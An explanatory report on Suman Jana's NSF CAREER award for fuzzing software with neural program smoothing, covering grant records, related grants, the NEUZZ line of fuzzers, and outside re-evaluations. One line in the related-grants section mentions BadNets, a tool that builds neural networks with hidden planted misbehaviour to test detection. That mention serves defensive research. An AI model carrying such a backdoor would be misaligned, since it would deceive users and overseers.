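# The NSF CAREER Award to Suman Jana at Columbia University, and His Research on Testing Software and Neural Networks

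## What the award funded, for how much and for how long

Suman Jana is a computer scientist at Columbia University who works on software security. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that pays for much of the country's academic research, gave him a five-year CAREER award for a project called "Efficient Fuzzing with Neural Program Smoothing". The project's purpose was to use neural networks to find bugs in conventional software. People sometimes mistakenly describe the award as a grant for testing machine-learning systems, which would mean looking for faults in the neural networks themselves.

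The confusion is understandable because Jana has worked on both problems in the same years, and Columbia researchers held other grants that did fund neural network testing.

CAREER (Faculty Early Career Development) grants run for five years and go to junior faculty who combine research with teaching. Columbia Engineering's *Profs. Karen Kasza and James Teherani Win 2018 NSF CAREER Awards* describes them as NSF's most prestigious award for faculty at that stage. They are competitive, but Columbia Engineering (2019) announced ten winners that year, four of them in computer science, and counted 23 since 2015.

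### Fuzzing, gradients and verification

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes, failed internal checks and corrupted memory. The tester does not need to know the correct output, because a crash is enough to show that something is wrong. Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. An image viewer, for example, rejects any file that does not begin with the bytes of an image format, so the code after that check never runs.

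Most popular fuzzers deal with this by a kind of evolution. They start from a set of valid inputs, called seeds, change some bytes at random or splice two seeds together, and run the program on the results. They add any useful new input to the set, usually meaning one that raised the code coverage, and repeat the cycle. A common measure is edge coverage, the number of distinct jumps between blocks of the program's code that the tests have exercised so far. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) and libFuzzer, both associated with Google, work this way.

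Such fuzzers have found many real vulnerabilities, but they tend to get stuck trying redundant inputs and miss bugs deep in the program's logic. Hvala (2019), in *Computer Science Professor Suman Jana Wins NSF Career Award*, quotes Jana as blaming the evolutionary algorithms, which "tend to be inefficient at solving high-dimensional structured problems". A 10,000-byte file has 10,000 dimensions, and random changes will mostly land on bytes that don't affect the branch the fuzzer needs to reach.

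Jana's alternative came from the way engineers train neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training consists of adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody does this by random trial. The trainer computes a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a function's output changes as its inputs change. For a function f with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the gradient ∇f is the list of n slopes, one per input, and for a small change δ

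f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ.

One calculation therefore shows which inputs matter and whether to increase or decrease each one. Jana's project uses the result to adjust the bytes of a test file, rather than the weights that are adjusted in training.

Programs do not have useful gradients, however. Suppose a program runs a block of code only if a length field in the file is greater than 100. A graph of whether the block runs (0 for no, 1 for yes) against the length is flat at 0 up to 100, then jumps to 1 and is flat again. At a length of 40 the slope is zero, so the gradient does not show that a larger value would help. A smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1 around 100 would have a small positive slope at 40, which a search could follow upwards. Neural program smoothing trains a neural network to imitate a program's branching, so that the network supplies such smooth curves and their gradients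 can guide the choice of test inputs.

All of this is testing, which looks for failures. Verification tries to prove that there are none by reasoning about all possible inputs at once. A crashing input proves that a program has a bug, but failing to find one proves very little, because there are usually too many inputs to try. Eight bytes of input can take 2⁶⁴ different values, and a fuzzer that managed a million runs a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

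The same distinction applies to neural networks. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a stop sign, and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. Testing means searching for an altered photograph within that limit that gets a different label, while robustness verification means proving that every photograph within the limit gets the same label.

### What the grant records contain

The project ran from 1 May 2019 to 30 April 2024, with Jana as principal investigator, according to Columbia University's *CAREER* entry in a register of the university's research. The entry gives the project's status as "finished". It is on a demonstration version of the register, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but its dates match the five years that Columbia announced.

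The entry also includes the project's abstract, which is the best evidence of what NSF agreed to fund. The abstract describes fuzzing and the weakness of evolutionary search, then proposes continuous optimisation, meaning search guided by gradients, as the remedy. The plan has two technical parts. The first is a method for learning smooth approximations of programs, using surrogate neural networks (networks that stand in for the program) and "graybox" instrumentation, which records the parts of the code that each input reaches. The second addresses a common problem with gradient search, which can stall at a solution that is better than those nearby but may not be the best overall.

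The project was to borrow two techniques from global optimisation. Branch-and-bound divides the space of possible inputs into regions, computes a limit on how good any input in each region could be, and discards a region if its limit is worse than an input already found. Cutting-plane algorithms add linear constraints to a simplified version of the problem to remove areas that contain no solution to the original problem.

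The last benefit described in the abstract concerns software "used by billions of users across the world". According to the abstract, the project would also provide open-source data and tools, a curriculum and training. The abstract does not include plans to test or verify neural networks.

Part of the case for the method is that gradient-guided optimisation clearly beats evolutionary search at training neural networks, so it should do better at fuzzing too. But engineers design neural networks to have usable gradients, whereas the gradients used for fuzzing come from a surrogate for the program. If the surrogate is inaccurate at a branch, its gradients point to the wrong bytes. The abstract names the discontinuities in real programs as a key challenge, so Jana and NSF knew of the difficulty from the start.

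Jana's plan for dividing the work and the money over the five years is not public. According to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, the agency's database provides only abstracts, and proposals remain the confidential property of the institutions that submitted them.

Hvala's announcement, which Columbia published on 24 April 2019, gives the award as $500,000 over five years, but Columbia University's register lists NSF funding of $274,033, about 55% of that. The announced figure may be rounded, since the school's notice of its ten winners gave $500,000 for each, while a separate notice for one of them, Baishakhi Ray, gave $530,143. But rounding cannot explain the $225,967 difference between the two figures for Jana's award.

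Columbia announced $500,000 for Jana's award, but its register shows $274,033. The register's *CAREER* entry for Ray's project has the same start and end dates and lists $282,774, about 53% of the sum announced for it. The similar shortfalls suggest that the difference comes from how the register counts money, and make it less likely that NSF cut Jana's grant in particular. Neither entry gives a reason.

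The register gives no NSF award number either. One unconfirmed candidate is 1842456, which appears as "CNS-18-42456" in the acknowledgements of several of Jana's fuzzing papers. Two of those papers list that number among their NSF grants and then credit "a NSF CAREER award" separately, which suggests they are different awards. This is not conclusive, because one of the two lists also prints the same number twice in different formats.

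### Three grants that resemble it

Three other grants from 2018 and 2019 are close enough in subject, people or timing to be mistaken for this one.

Jana shared one of them with researchers at New York University (NYU). CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI*, a project page on a site for research on computer-controlled physical systems, gives August 2018 to July 2021 as the period of Columbia's part. The aim was to test, verify and debug deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers. The abstract names four tools:

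- DeepXplore, for automated testing of neural networks
- BadNets, which generates networks with known hidden misbehaviour, so that researchers can check whether DeepXplore catches it
- SafetyNets, for verifiable execution of networks on rented cloud computers
- VisualBackProp, for visual debugging

The researchers planned to demonstrate the tools together on an autonomous driving system. The grant was for $900,000 over three years, according to NYU's *Seeking a New Element in Artificial Intelligence*. People who have heard that NSF paid Jana to test AI systems are probably thinking of this grant.

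People who think Jana's project was about testing deep-learning applications are most likely confusing it with Baishakhi Ray's. Ray was also an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia and also won a CAREER award in 2019, and the university published the two notices one day apart. Young (2019), in *Computer Science Professor Baishakhi Ray Wins NSF Career Award*, describes Ray's plan to build a framework called DeepTest for deep-learning applications such as autonomous cars and medical diagnosis. DeepTest was to generate realistic test cases and examine the training data along with the model, because a network's behaviour can change drastically when the data change.

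Like the CAREER award, the Army Research Office (ARO) grant was for fuzzing ordinary software. Columbia Engineering's *Suman Jana Awarded an ARO Young Investigator Award* gives the title as "Building Efficient Fuzzers using Automata Learning" and the sum as $360,000 over four years. Columbia University's *Suman Jana Awarded an ARO Young Investigator Award* (2018) dates the news to 1 June 2018. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input. Jana's idea was to learn such a model from all the inputs tried so far and use it to generate new ones. The complaint about evolutionary fuzzers is the same as in the CAREER abstract, but a different kind of model replaces random mutation.

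| Grant | Holder | Funder | Announced sum | Period | What the researchers were to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Efficient Fuzzing with Neural Program Smoothing" (CAREER) | Jana | NSF | $500,000 | May 2019 to April 2024 | Ordinary software, with the help of neural networks |
| "Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI" | Researchers at NYU and Columbia, Jana among them | NSF | $900,000 in all | August 2018 to July 2021 (Columbia's part) | Neural networks |
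| "Systematic Software Testing for Deep Learning Applications" (CAREER) | Ray | NSF | $530,143 | May 2019 to April 2024 | Neural networks and their training data |
| "Building Efficient Fuzzers using Automata Learning" | Jana | Army Research Office | $360,000 | Four years, announced June 2018 | Ordinary software, with the help of learned automata |

### Which papers credit the award

Some of the work that readers might associate with the award predates it. Jana and colleagues published DeepXplore in 2017, two years before the funding began. The first version of NEUZZ, the fuzzer that introduced neural program smoothing, appeared in July 2018, ten months before the funding began. The NEUZZ paper's subtitle, "Efficient Fuzzing with Neural Program Smoothing", has the same words as the award's title. The central idea therefore already existed in working form, and NSF was paying to extend it.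 This is fairly common with research grants, because early results help persuade reviewers.

The main public record of which later work the award funded is the acknowledgements in papers, where authors thank their funders. The table covers five papers Jana co-wrote. Three present fuzzers or parts of fuzzers: NEUZZ; MTFuzz, a successor that learns from several measures of coverage at once; and K-Scheduler, which selects the seeds a fuzzer should alter next. The other two, *Beta-CROWN* (2021) and *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), present tools for robustness verification. The 2022 tool is called GCP-CROWN.

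| Paper | Year | Credit to a CAREER award | Other funders credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUZZ | 2018, revised for a 2019 conference | None under that name | Seven numbered NSF grants, including CNS-18-42456 and CNS-18-01426; three from the Office of Naval Research; an Army Young Investigator award; Google; Amazon |
| MTFuzz | 2020 | Yes, without a number or a holder's name | Eight numbered NSF grants, including the same two; the Office of Naval Research; the Army award; Google; Capital One; J.P. Morgan |
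| *Beta-CROWN* | 2021 | Yes, without a number or a holder's name; also a different CAREER award, numbered 2048280 | Four other numbered NSF grants, including CNS-18-01426; the Army award; the Air Force Research Laboratory; Google; Capital One; J.P. Morgan; Bosch |
| K-Scheduler | 2022 | Yes, without a number or a holder's name | CNS-18-42456 and CNS-18-01426; an NSF fellowship for one author; Google; J.P. Morgan; Capital One |
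| *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (GCP-CROWN) | 2022 | Yes, naming Jana as the holder | Four numbered NSF grants, including 2048280; the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation; Bosch |

Only the GCP-CROWN paper links the award to Jana by name: "Suman Jana acknowledges the NSF CAREER award." MTFuzz, *Beta-CROWN* and K-Scheduler credit a CAREER award without naming its holder. The MTFuzz credit looks doubtful because Ray is also an author and held a CAREER award over exactly the same dates. But that credit, which gives no award number, is part of a list (the Army award, the CAREER award, then Google, Capital One and J.P. Morgan) that also appears in the same order in *Beta-CROWN*, where Ray is not an author. K-Scheduler has most of the same items, and Jana's co-authors there were doctoral students, who are not eligible for CAREER awards. The list looks like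 Jana's usual list of funders. If so, all three credits are to his award, though for MTFuzz and *Beta-CROWN* this remains an inference.

CAREER-2048280 must be someone else's award. NSF award numbers begin with the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal, and a proposal from 2020 cannot have led to an award in 2019.

NEUZZ, MTFuzz and *Beta-CROWN* credit "ARL", the Army Research Laboratory. The Army Research Office is part of that laboratory, so this is almost certainly Jana's grant for automata learning. NEUZZ and MTFuzz use neural networks, and *Beta-CROWN* is not about fuzzing, so the group evidently did not limit each grant to papers that fitted its title.

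An acknowledgement is good evidence that an award gave some support but poor evidence of how much, because authors do not state each award's share. The same wording may cover three years of a student's salary or a few weeks of a professor's summer pay. The MTFuzz list has fourteen entries after duplicates are removed, and nobody outside the group could say which of them were essential to the paper. Between May 2019 and July 2021, Jana's CAREER award, his share of the NYU-Columbia grant and, very likely, the Army award were all running, and one student could have drawn on all three for a single project.

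The absence of a credit is equally hard to interpret. NEUZZ does not mention a CAREER award, which fits the dates, but if 1842456 turns out to be the award's number, then NEUZZ does credit it. That credit would apply to the revised version, since Columbia did not announce the award until March 2019.

The two verification papers address a subject outside the award's abstract, but they use techniques that the abstract proposed for searching a smoothed program. *Beta-CROWN* uses branch-and-bound to verify neural networks, and *GCP-CROWN* adds cutting planes to that approach. A surrogate for a program is itself a neural network, so a method for finding the extreme values of a network's output could in principle be used for both verification and fuzzing. That could be why Jana credited the award on these papers, but neither paper explains the credit or applies its method to fuzzing.

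## How the funded method works and what its authors measured

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains how neural program smoothing works and compares NEUZZ with ten other fuzzers. Dongdong She, then a doctoral student in Jana's group, is the first author of that paper and of most of the fuzzing papers that followed.

### Why random mutation stalls

The paper's example is a short program that takes two numbers, a and b, and computes 3^(a+b). The bug is in one of its three branches, which runs only when the result is between 1 and 2, so a + b must be between 0 and about 0.63. If a and b can each range from minus a million to a million, a random pair meets this condition about once in three million tries.

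Suppose a fuzzer has already covered the other two branches. A pair that adds up to 0.7 is very close to the bug and one that adds up to 700,000 is far from it, but both take the same branch and neither adds coverage. An evolutionary fuzzer therefore discards both, and neither helps it choose its next input.

The expression 3^(a+b) is smooth and has a usable gradient. But the fuzzer records only which branch ran, and that record is flat with sudden jumps, as in the earlier example of a file's length field. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019), another paper from Jana's group, identifies bitwise operations and integer arithmetic, as well as branches, as obstacles to using gradients.

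The textbook way to smooth a function f is to replace its value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it:

f̃(x) = ∫ f(a) g(x − a) da,

where g is a smooth curve, often bell-shaped, that sets the weights. Nobody can work out this integral for a program of 50,000 lines. Estimating it from sampled inputs can give large errors, and deriving it by symbolic analysis of the code is too slow for large programs. NEUZZ instead trains a neural network on records of which inputs reached which edges. In the example, a network trained on the two covered branches changes its output gradually between them, and a search that follows the slope from one towards the other has to cross the narrow strip where the bug is.

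### From an hour of AFL to a million new files

NEUZZ trains its network on inputs generated by running AFL for an hour on a single processor core. This produced about 2,000 inputs per program on average. Dongdong She and colleagues left out files larger than 10 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the total, and padded shorter ones with zero bytes to make them all the same length.

Each input comes with an edge bitmap, a row of 0s and 1s that has a 1 for every edge the input reached. The network predicts this bitmap from the bytes of the file, giving a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. The version that did best in the authors' trials had just one hidden layer (between input and output) with 4,096 units, and training took less than two minutes on a graphics card.

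Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the binary cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predictions are from the record:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log fᵢ(x, θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ(x, θ))].

Here n is the number of edges, yᵢ is the recorded 0 or 1 for edge i, and fᵢ(x, θ) is the network's prediction for input x. If the input reached an edge and the network predicted 0.9, that edge adds about 0.11 to the sum. A prediction of 0.1 would add 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

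The full bitmap has about 65,536 entries. NEUZZ drops edges that no input has reached, because there is nothing to learn from them, and merges edges that always occur together into one label. This leaves about 4,000 labels. NEUZZ repeats this step at each retraining, so it can separate two merged edges once an input reaches one without the other.

To make new inputs, NEUZZ takes a seed and an edge and computes the gradient of that edge's output with respect to the bytes of the seed, ∂fᵢ/∂x. It then changes the bytes whose gradients have the largest absolute values. In an invented example, a seed has the bytes 10, 200, 250 and 7, with gradients of 0.02, −0.60, 0.45 and 0.01. If NEUZZ changes two bytes, it lowers the second, whose gradient is negative, and raises the third, whose gradient is positive. A step of 10 gives 10, 190, 255 and 7, because NEUZZ caps the third byte at 255, the largest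 value a byte can hold. It also steps the other way, which gives 10, 210, 240 and 7. NEUZZ tries both directions for every step size up to 255, then repeats the process with larger and larger groups of bytes.

The size of a gradient thus affects only the ranking. NEUZZ tries both directions, so the signs determine only whether two bytes in a group move together or in opposite directions. This makes the search fairly tolerant of a poor model, because the network's estimates of how much each byte matters can be far off as long as the right bytes rank near the top.

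Ten rounds of this turn one seed into 5,120 new files. NEUZZ uses two seeds for each of 100 randomly chosen edges, or about a million files in total, and runs them all on the real program. It then retrains the network on the files that reached new edges, together with older examples that had added coverage when they first appeared, so the network doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

This procedure does not quite match the 3^(a+b) example. NEUZZ drops edges that no input has reached, so the network has no output for the buggy branch, and no gradient can point to it directly. (The paper calls the 100 chosen edges "unexplored", which presumably means that the particular seed misses them.) In *NEUZZ*, the slides for their conference talk, She, Pei and colleagues argue that the search should work anyway, because most branches in real programs depend on the same few critical parts of the input,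 and so bytes that affect known branches are good ones to change when looking for unknown ones. That is plausible for a file header, but less so for a branch that depends on bytes no other branch has used.

### Bugs and coverage in the original tests

In the main experiment, six fuzzers ran for 24 hours on ten real programs that read formats such as PDF, JPEG and ZIP. All started from the same set of inputs, which AFL had generated in one hour. NEUZZ found 60 bugs, AFL found 29, and the other four found between 7 and 27. Most of NEUZZ's lead over AFL came from two programs. NEUZZ found 16 bugs to AFL's 4 in readelf, which displays the structure of compiled programs, and 20 to AFL's 7 in strip, which removes unneeded information from such programs. In the other eight programs combined, NEUZZ found 24 bugs and AFL found 18.

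Several of the bugs came from extreme values. NEUZZ sent strip into an endless loop by putting a huge number in a size field, and it crashed readelf with a file that declared zero sections. NEUZZ is well suited to finding such bugs because it runs the important bytes through their whole range.

For coverage, She and colleagues count only the edges each fuzzer reached that the starting inputs had not. The results look even stronger by this measure. The last column below adds the starting coverage back in, using the paper's figures for AFL's first hour.

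| Program | Edges reached by the starting inputs | New edges, NEUZZ | New edges, AFL | NEUZZ/AFL ratio, new edges | NEUZZ/AFL ratio, all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 4,490 | 4,942 | 746 | 6.6 | 1.80 |
| nm | 3,779 | 2,056 | 1,418 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| objdump | 5,196 | 2,318 | 257 | 9.0 | 1.38 |
| size | 2,578 | 2,262 | 1,236 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| strip | 5,789 | 3,177 | 856 | 3.7 | 1.35 |
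| libjpeg | 3,117 | 1,022 | 94 | 10.9 | 1.29 |
| libxml | 6,691 | 1,596 | 517 | 3.1 | 1.15 |
| mupdf | 4,624 | 487 | 370 | 1.3 | 1.02 |
| zlib | 1,479 | 376 | 374 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| harfbuzz | 8,279 | 6,081 | 3,255 | 1.9 | 1.25 |

The average ratio falls from about 4.1 to about 1.26. Counting new edges is a reasonable way to compare fuzzers that ran for a day from the same starting point, and later edges are usually harder to reach than early ones. But the paper's headline claim of three times more edge coverage does not mean that NEUZZ tested three times as much of each program. The paper also gives only one figure for each fuzzer on each program, with no spread across repeated runs, although results can vary considerably because fuzzing is random.

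The second test used LAVA-M, four small programs in which researchers had planted bugs. Each bug triggers only when four particular bytes match a "magic number", and random guessing would have to search about 4.3 billion combinations. For this test the authors added instrumentation that exposes the comparison one byte at a time. NEUZZ uses the gradient to find the first byte that matters, then tries 256 values for each of the four, or 1,024 in all. In five hours it found all the listed bugs in three programs and 1,582 of 2,136 in the fourth. Angora, the best earlier fuzzer on this set, had found all the listed bugs in the same three programs and slightly fewer, 1,541, in the fourth.

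The third test used 50 programs picked at random from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. With six hours per program, NEUZZ found bugs in 31 of them and AFL in 21. Driller, which combines fuzzing with a solver that works out the conditions for reaching a branch, found bugs in 25. NEUZZ's 31 included every program in which AFL or Driller found a bug. One bug appeared only after the input contained the word VISUALIZE, which AFL did not generate in six hours. NEUZZ again had the extra instrumentation for magic numbers, so its lead over AFL may not be due entirely to the gradients.

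A comparison with a linear model comes closer to testing the neural network itself. She and colleagues removed the non-linear part of the hidden layer and ran each version for a million mutations on four programs. The full network reached more new edges on all four, with 260 against the linear model's 93 on mupdf, 256 against 117 on libxml, and 89 against 63 on libjpeg. Its lead on readelf was proportionally much smaller, at 1,800 against 1,723. A linear model ranks the bytes for a given edge in the same order whatever the seed, so its strong result on readelf suggests that the important bytes in that program's input files are mostly in the same places. Retraining during the run increased the number of new edges on all four programs, reaching 2,020 on readelf.

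### What the group built next

MTFuzz kept neural smoothing and tried to give the network more to learn from. In She, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *MTFuzz*, the network predicts three things about each input. The first is ordinary edge coverage. The second gives partial credit for near misses, with a value of 0.5 for an edge that the input missed although it reached the code just before it. The third records the chain of function calls through which the input reached each edge. All three predictions pass through a shared layer of 512 numbers, and the fuzzer scores each byte by its total influence on that layer:

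S(xᵢ) = Σⱼ |∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the byte and zⱼ is the jth number in the layer. MTFuzz takes the 1,024 highest-scoring bytes and tries every value from 0 to 255 in each. The gradient's sign, which already mattered little in NEUZZ, drops out altogether.

MTFuzz also changes the loss function. Most inputs miss most edges, so a network can have high accuracy while failing to identify the rare cases where an input does reach an edge, which a fuzzer most needs. With ordinary cross-entropy, MTFuzz's network correctly identified about 75% of the edges that inputs had reached. Penalising failures to identify these edges more heavily raised this to 90%. NEUZZ's reported test accuracy of around 95% could hide the same weakness.

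MTFuzz found 71 bugs against NEUZZ's 60 and reached 1,277 more new edges on average across ten programs. The bug counts for NEUZZ, AFL and AFLFast (an AFL variant) are the same for each program as in the 2018 paper. Repeated random searches would rarely produce identical counts, so the authors may have reused the old ones.

The coverage figures are new, averaged over five runs, and less favorable to NEUZZ than the original ones. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, NEUZZ reached 1,245 new edges and AFL reached 1,416. With the compiler setting from the original NEUZZ tests, AFL's lead narrowed to 1,496 against 1,456, but in 2018 NEUZZ had led by 2,056 to 1,418. FairFuzz, an evolutionary fuzzer missing from the 2018 comparison, beat NEUZZ on five of the ten programs in the main set of runs, one of them narrowly. The group's own figures had therefore weakened the case against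 evolutionary search by 2020, before outside researchers raised doubts.

Ryan and colleagues kept the gradients but computed them on the program itself instead of a surrogate network. For each operation in the program, their tool tries a few nearby values and measures how much the result changes, then combines these local slopes using a version of the chain rule from calculus. If a program multiplies a number by 4 and then takes the remainder after dividing by 4, the answer is always 0, and the tool correctly reports a slope of 0. Using these gradients raised NEUZZ's coverage by about 13% on average, so the neural surrogate had evidently missed useful information in the program.

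K-Scheduler does not use neural smoothing at all. It leaves the mutations to an existing fuzzer and decides which seed to mutate next. She, Shah and Jana (2022), in *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis*, treat the program as a map of code blocks joined by jumps and give each unvisited block a score:

cᵢ = α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ cⱼ + βᵢ.

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a jump leads from block i to block j and 0 otherwise. The base score βᵢ is lower for blocks that many mutations have approached without entering, and α, set to 0.5, halves the contribution of code at each further step. Seeds get scores the same way. In the paper's example, a seed next to a dead-end block with a score of 0.3 gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. A second seed is next to both that block and one with a score of 1.7, which has more unexplored code behind it. This seed gets 1 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 1.7) = 2, so the fuzzer mutates it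 first.

In ten 24-hour runs on each of 12 programs from FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers, K-Scheduler achieved 25.89% more "feature coverage" than Entropic, a leading scheduler for libFuzzer. Feature coverage also counts how often an input takes each branch. K-Scheduler's gains with AFL were much smaller. The paper's summary reports 4.21% more edge coverage than the "next-best" scheduler, but the results show a lead of only 2.89% over AFL's default scheduler. K-Scheduler also used two processor cores, while the other schedulers used one, though its extra calculations took little time.

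FOX has no neural network either, but it brings back the idea of following a slope. She, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *FOX*, measure how far an input is from switching a branch the other way. For a branch that tests whether x ≤ 15, the distance is 16 − x. Coverage is the same for every x up to 15, while this distance shrinks steadily as x rises, so the fuzzer has the slope that NEUZZ needed a network to supply. At x = 5 the distance is 11. If a trial at x = 7 gives 9, the slope is (9 − 11)/(7 − 5) = −1, and Newton's method, which follows a straight line to the point where it reaches zero, gives

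x − distance/slope = 5 − 11/(−1) = 16.

FOX switches the branch with one calculation. It focuses on branches where it has reached only one side, and prioritises those where recent mutations have been reducing the distance. The method works poorly where the distance changes irregularly, as with checksums and hash functions.

The authors ran FOX on each program ten times, for 24 hours each time. FOX reached 26.45% more edges on average than AFL++, the maintained successor to AFL, across 15 large programs and 6.59% more on FuzzBench. Its lead fell to 16.98% and 0.95% when they turned on an AFL++ option that also looks at the values a branch compares. With a dictionary of likely strings, FOX found 20 bugs, eight of them previously unknown. The paper dates from June 2024, just after the grant period ended, and credits an NSF CAREER award. Dongdong She had moved to the Hong Kong University of Science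 and Technology by then, and Jana is the last author.

The K-Scheduler and FOX papers don't include comparisons with NEUZZ or MTFuzz. They compare their fuzzers only with versions of the evolutionary fuzzers that the CAREER project had set out to improve on, and both tools modify evolutionary fuzzers.

### Which planned techniques appeared

NEUZZ, which predates the award, already used two of the techniques in the abstract that Columbia University lists: surrogate neural networks and gradient-guided search. MTFuzz is the clearest case of the group developing both during the grant period. The authors also released the promised open-source tools, with code for NEUZZ, MTFuzz, K-Scheduler, FOX and the gradient tool by Ryan and colleagues.

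The group used branch-and-bound and cutting planes in its verification papers, but not in any of these four fuzzers. The NEUZZ paper left more sophisticated optimisation to future work.

The closest thing in the group's fuzzing work is MC2, a fuzzer that tries to reach one chosen place in a program. *MC2* (Shah, She and colleagues, 2022) divides the space of possible inputs into regions, estimates which region contains more inputs that reach the target, and narrows the search to it. If the estimates were perfect, 64 halvings would be enough to search all 2⁶⁴ values of an eight-byte input. Because they come from a small random sample of runs, MC2 keeps a weight for each region and can return to one that it marked down by mistake. On Magma, a standard set of known bugs, MC2 was 134 times faster on average than the next-best fuzzer of its kind.

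MC2 divides up the input space as branch-and-bound does, but its estimates carry no guarantee for arbitrary programs, unlike the limits that branch-and-bound calculates. MC2 makes its estimates by running the real program, so it is not the global search over a smoothed program that the abstract proposed.

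## What independent tests of the method found

Nearly all the results so far came from the people who built the fuzzers. Two outside groups have since re-tested neural program smoothing on larger sets of programs and found much smaller gains than the original papers reported. The second group also found that NEUZZ usually does worse than AFL, a finding Jana's group disputes.

### The 2022 test

*Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) was the first re-test. It tested NEUZZ, MTFuzz and AFL on 28 open-source programs. Nine were from the original papers' set of ten; the tenth, zlib, would not run. The other 19 were among the programs used most in fuzzing papers at leading conferences in 2020. Each fuzzer ran five times for 24 hours, and the paper did not count edges that AFL had found in its first hour.

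NEUZZ reached 22,395 edges on average, 10.5% more than AFL's 20,265, and MTFuzz reached 22,070, 8.9% more than AFL. Counting edges the way the original papers did raised NEUZZ's lead to 35.3%, still far short of the threefold gain in the 2018 paper. The results ranged from 31.2% below AFL on jhead, a small tool for reading photo headers, to 180.5% above it on readelf.

The results depend largely on which programs are tested. NEUZZ beat AFL on all nine of the original programs but on only 10 of the 19 new ones. Added up, the paper's counts show that NEUZZ reached 67% more edges than AFL on the original nine and 8% fewer on the new ones. Without one heavy loss on libsass, a style-sheet compiler, the two fuzzers are about level on the new programs. Five of the original nine programs belong to the same toolkit and read the same file format, so the 2018 tests gave a lot of weight to a format that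 suits NEUZZ. Wu and colleagues point instead to program size, because NEUZZ's lead tended to grow with the number of lines of code. They argue that in a small program, NEUZZ more often works on a branch whose other side it has already reached.

To test whether the gradients were useful, they built a version of NEUZZ that concentrates on the bytes with the smallest gradients instead of the largest. Normal NEUZZ reached 8.1% more edges than this reversed version, so ranking bytes by gradient does provide some information. But the reversed version did better than normal NEUZZ on five programs, and on average it reached 2.3% more edges than AFL. More complex types of neural network raised NEUZZ's coverage by only 1.2% to 3.3%.

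AFL's "havoc" stage, which makes random changes at random positions, found 2.26 new edges a second, against 0.26 for NEUZZ. The comparison somewhat favors havoc, because it starts from seeds supplied by AFL's slower, systematic stage. In response, Wu and colleagues built PreFuzz, which extends NEUZZ with random changes and avoids branches with nothing left to discover. PreFuzz reached 43.1% more edges than NEUZZ and found 149 distinct crashes, compared with 92 for NEUZZ.

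Adding only the random changes gave about two-thirds of that gain in coverage. This is awkward for a method meant to improve on random mutation. However, PreFuzz uses gradients to decide where to make the random changes, and its random stage found edges 62% faster than AFL's. Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether finding the important bytes requires a neural network.

### The 2023 test

Wu and colleagues did not include AFL++. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, did. They ran six fuzzers on 23 programs from two Google benchmark collections, 30 times each for 24 hours. This took more than 11 years of processor time and 5.5 years of graphics-card time. The fuzzers were:

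- AFL and AFL++
- HavocMAB, a version of AFL that learns during a run which random mutations work best
- NEUZZ and PreFuzz
- Neuzz++, their own reimplementation of NEUZZ as an add-on to AFL++

They ran these on MLFuzz, a test platform they built for fuzzers that use machine learning. They left out MTFuzz as impractical because the user has to compile each program in five ways.

#### Objections to the idea

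Two of their objections do not depend on any experiment. The first is that a smooth model is bound to be wrong at branches, where the program's behaviour jumps and where a fuzzer most needs the model to be right. The second is that the network cannot guide the fuzzer towards an edge that no input has reached, like the buggy branch in the 3^(a+b) example, because the training labels leave such edges out. Nicolae and colleagues conclude that when the network does lead to new edges, it is largely by accident.

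Neither objection rules out the method. Nicolae and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing that causes the errors also makes the gradients possible. NEUZZ needs only a rough ranking of the bytes. It looks for new edges indirectly, through the bytes that control known branches, and the reversed-gradient test by Wu and colleagues suggests that this works slightly better than picking the wrong bytes. The missing labels can be fixed, and PreFuzz already records the unreached neighbours of edges that inputs have reached.

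#### What they measured

AFL reached more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, and AFL++ did so on 22. AFL++ came first on 11 programs in the paper's table (ten in its text), HavocMAB on eight, and AFL and Neuzz++ on two each. These counts include edges from the first hour, but NEUZZ's original lead was still about 26% with those edges included, so the change of measure cannot explain why it fell behind.

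Neuzz++ gives a cleaner test of the neural network because it can be compared with AFL++, the same fuzzer without one. It did better than NEUZZ and PreFuzz on 21 programs, but AFL++ beat it on 19. It also rarely reached code that AFL++ missed. With all 30 runs combined, Neuzz++ added less than 0.5% more edges on 16 programs, and none on eight of those. On most programs, then, ordinary mutation would have been a better use of the time spent on the network.

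The likely reason is that the network learned very little. Nicolae and colleagues tested Neuzz++'s network on files held back from training. On harfbuzz, which handles fonts, its predictions were 93% accurate, but the average file reached only 6.9% of the edges, so predicting "not reached" every time would have scored about the same. Its precision (the share of edges predicted to be reached that were) and its recall (the share of reached edges that it predicted) were both 7%. Neither measure rose above 30% on any program. On libpng the predictions hardly changed from file to file, which means the network had learned which edges are common but not which files reach the rare ones.

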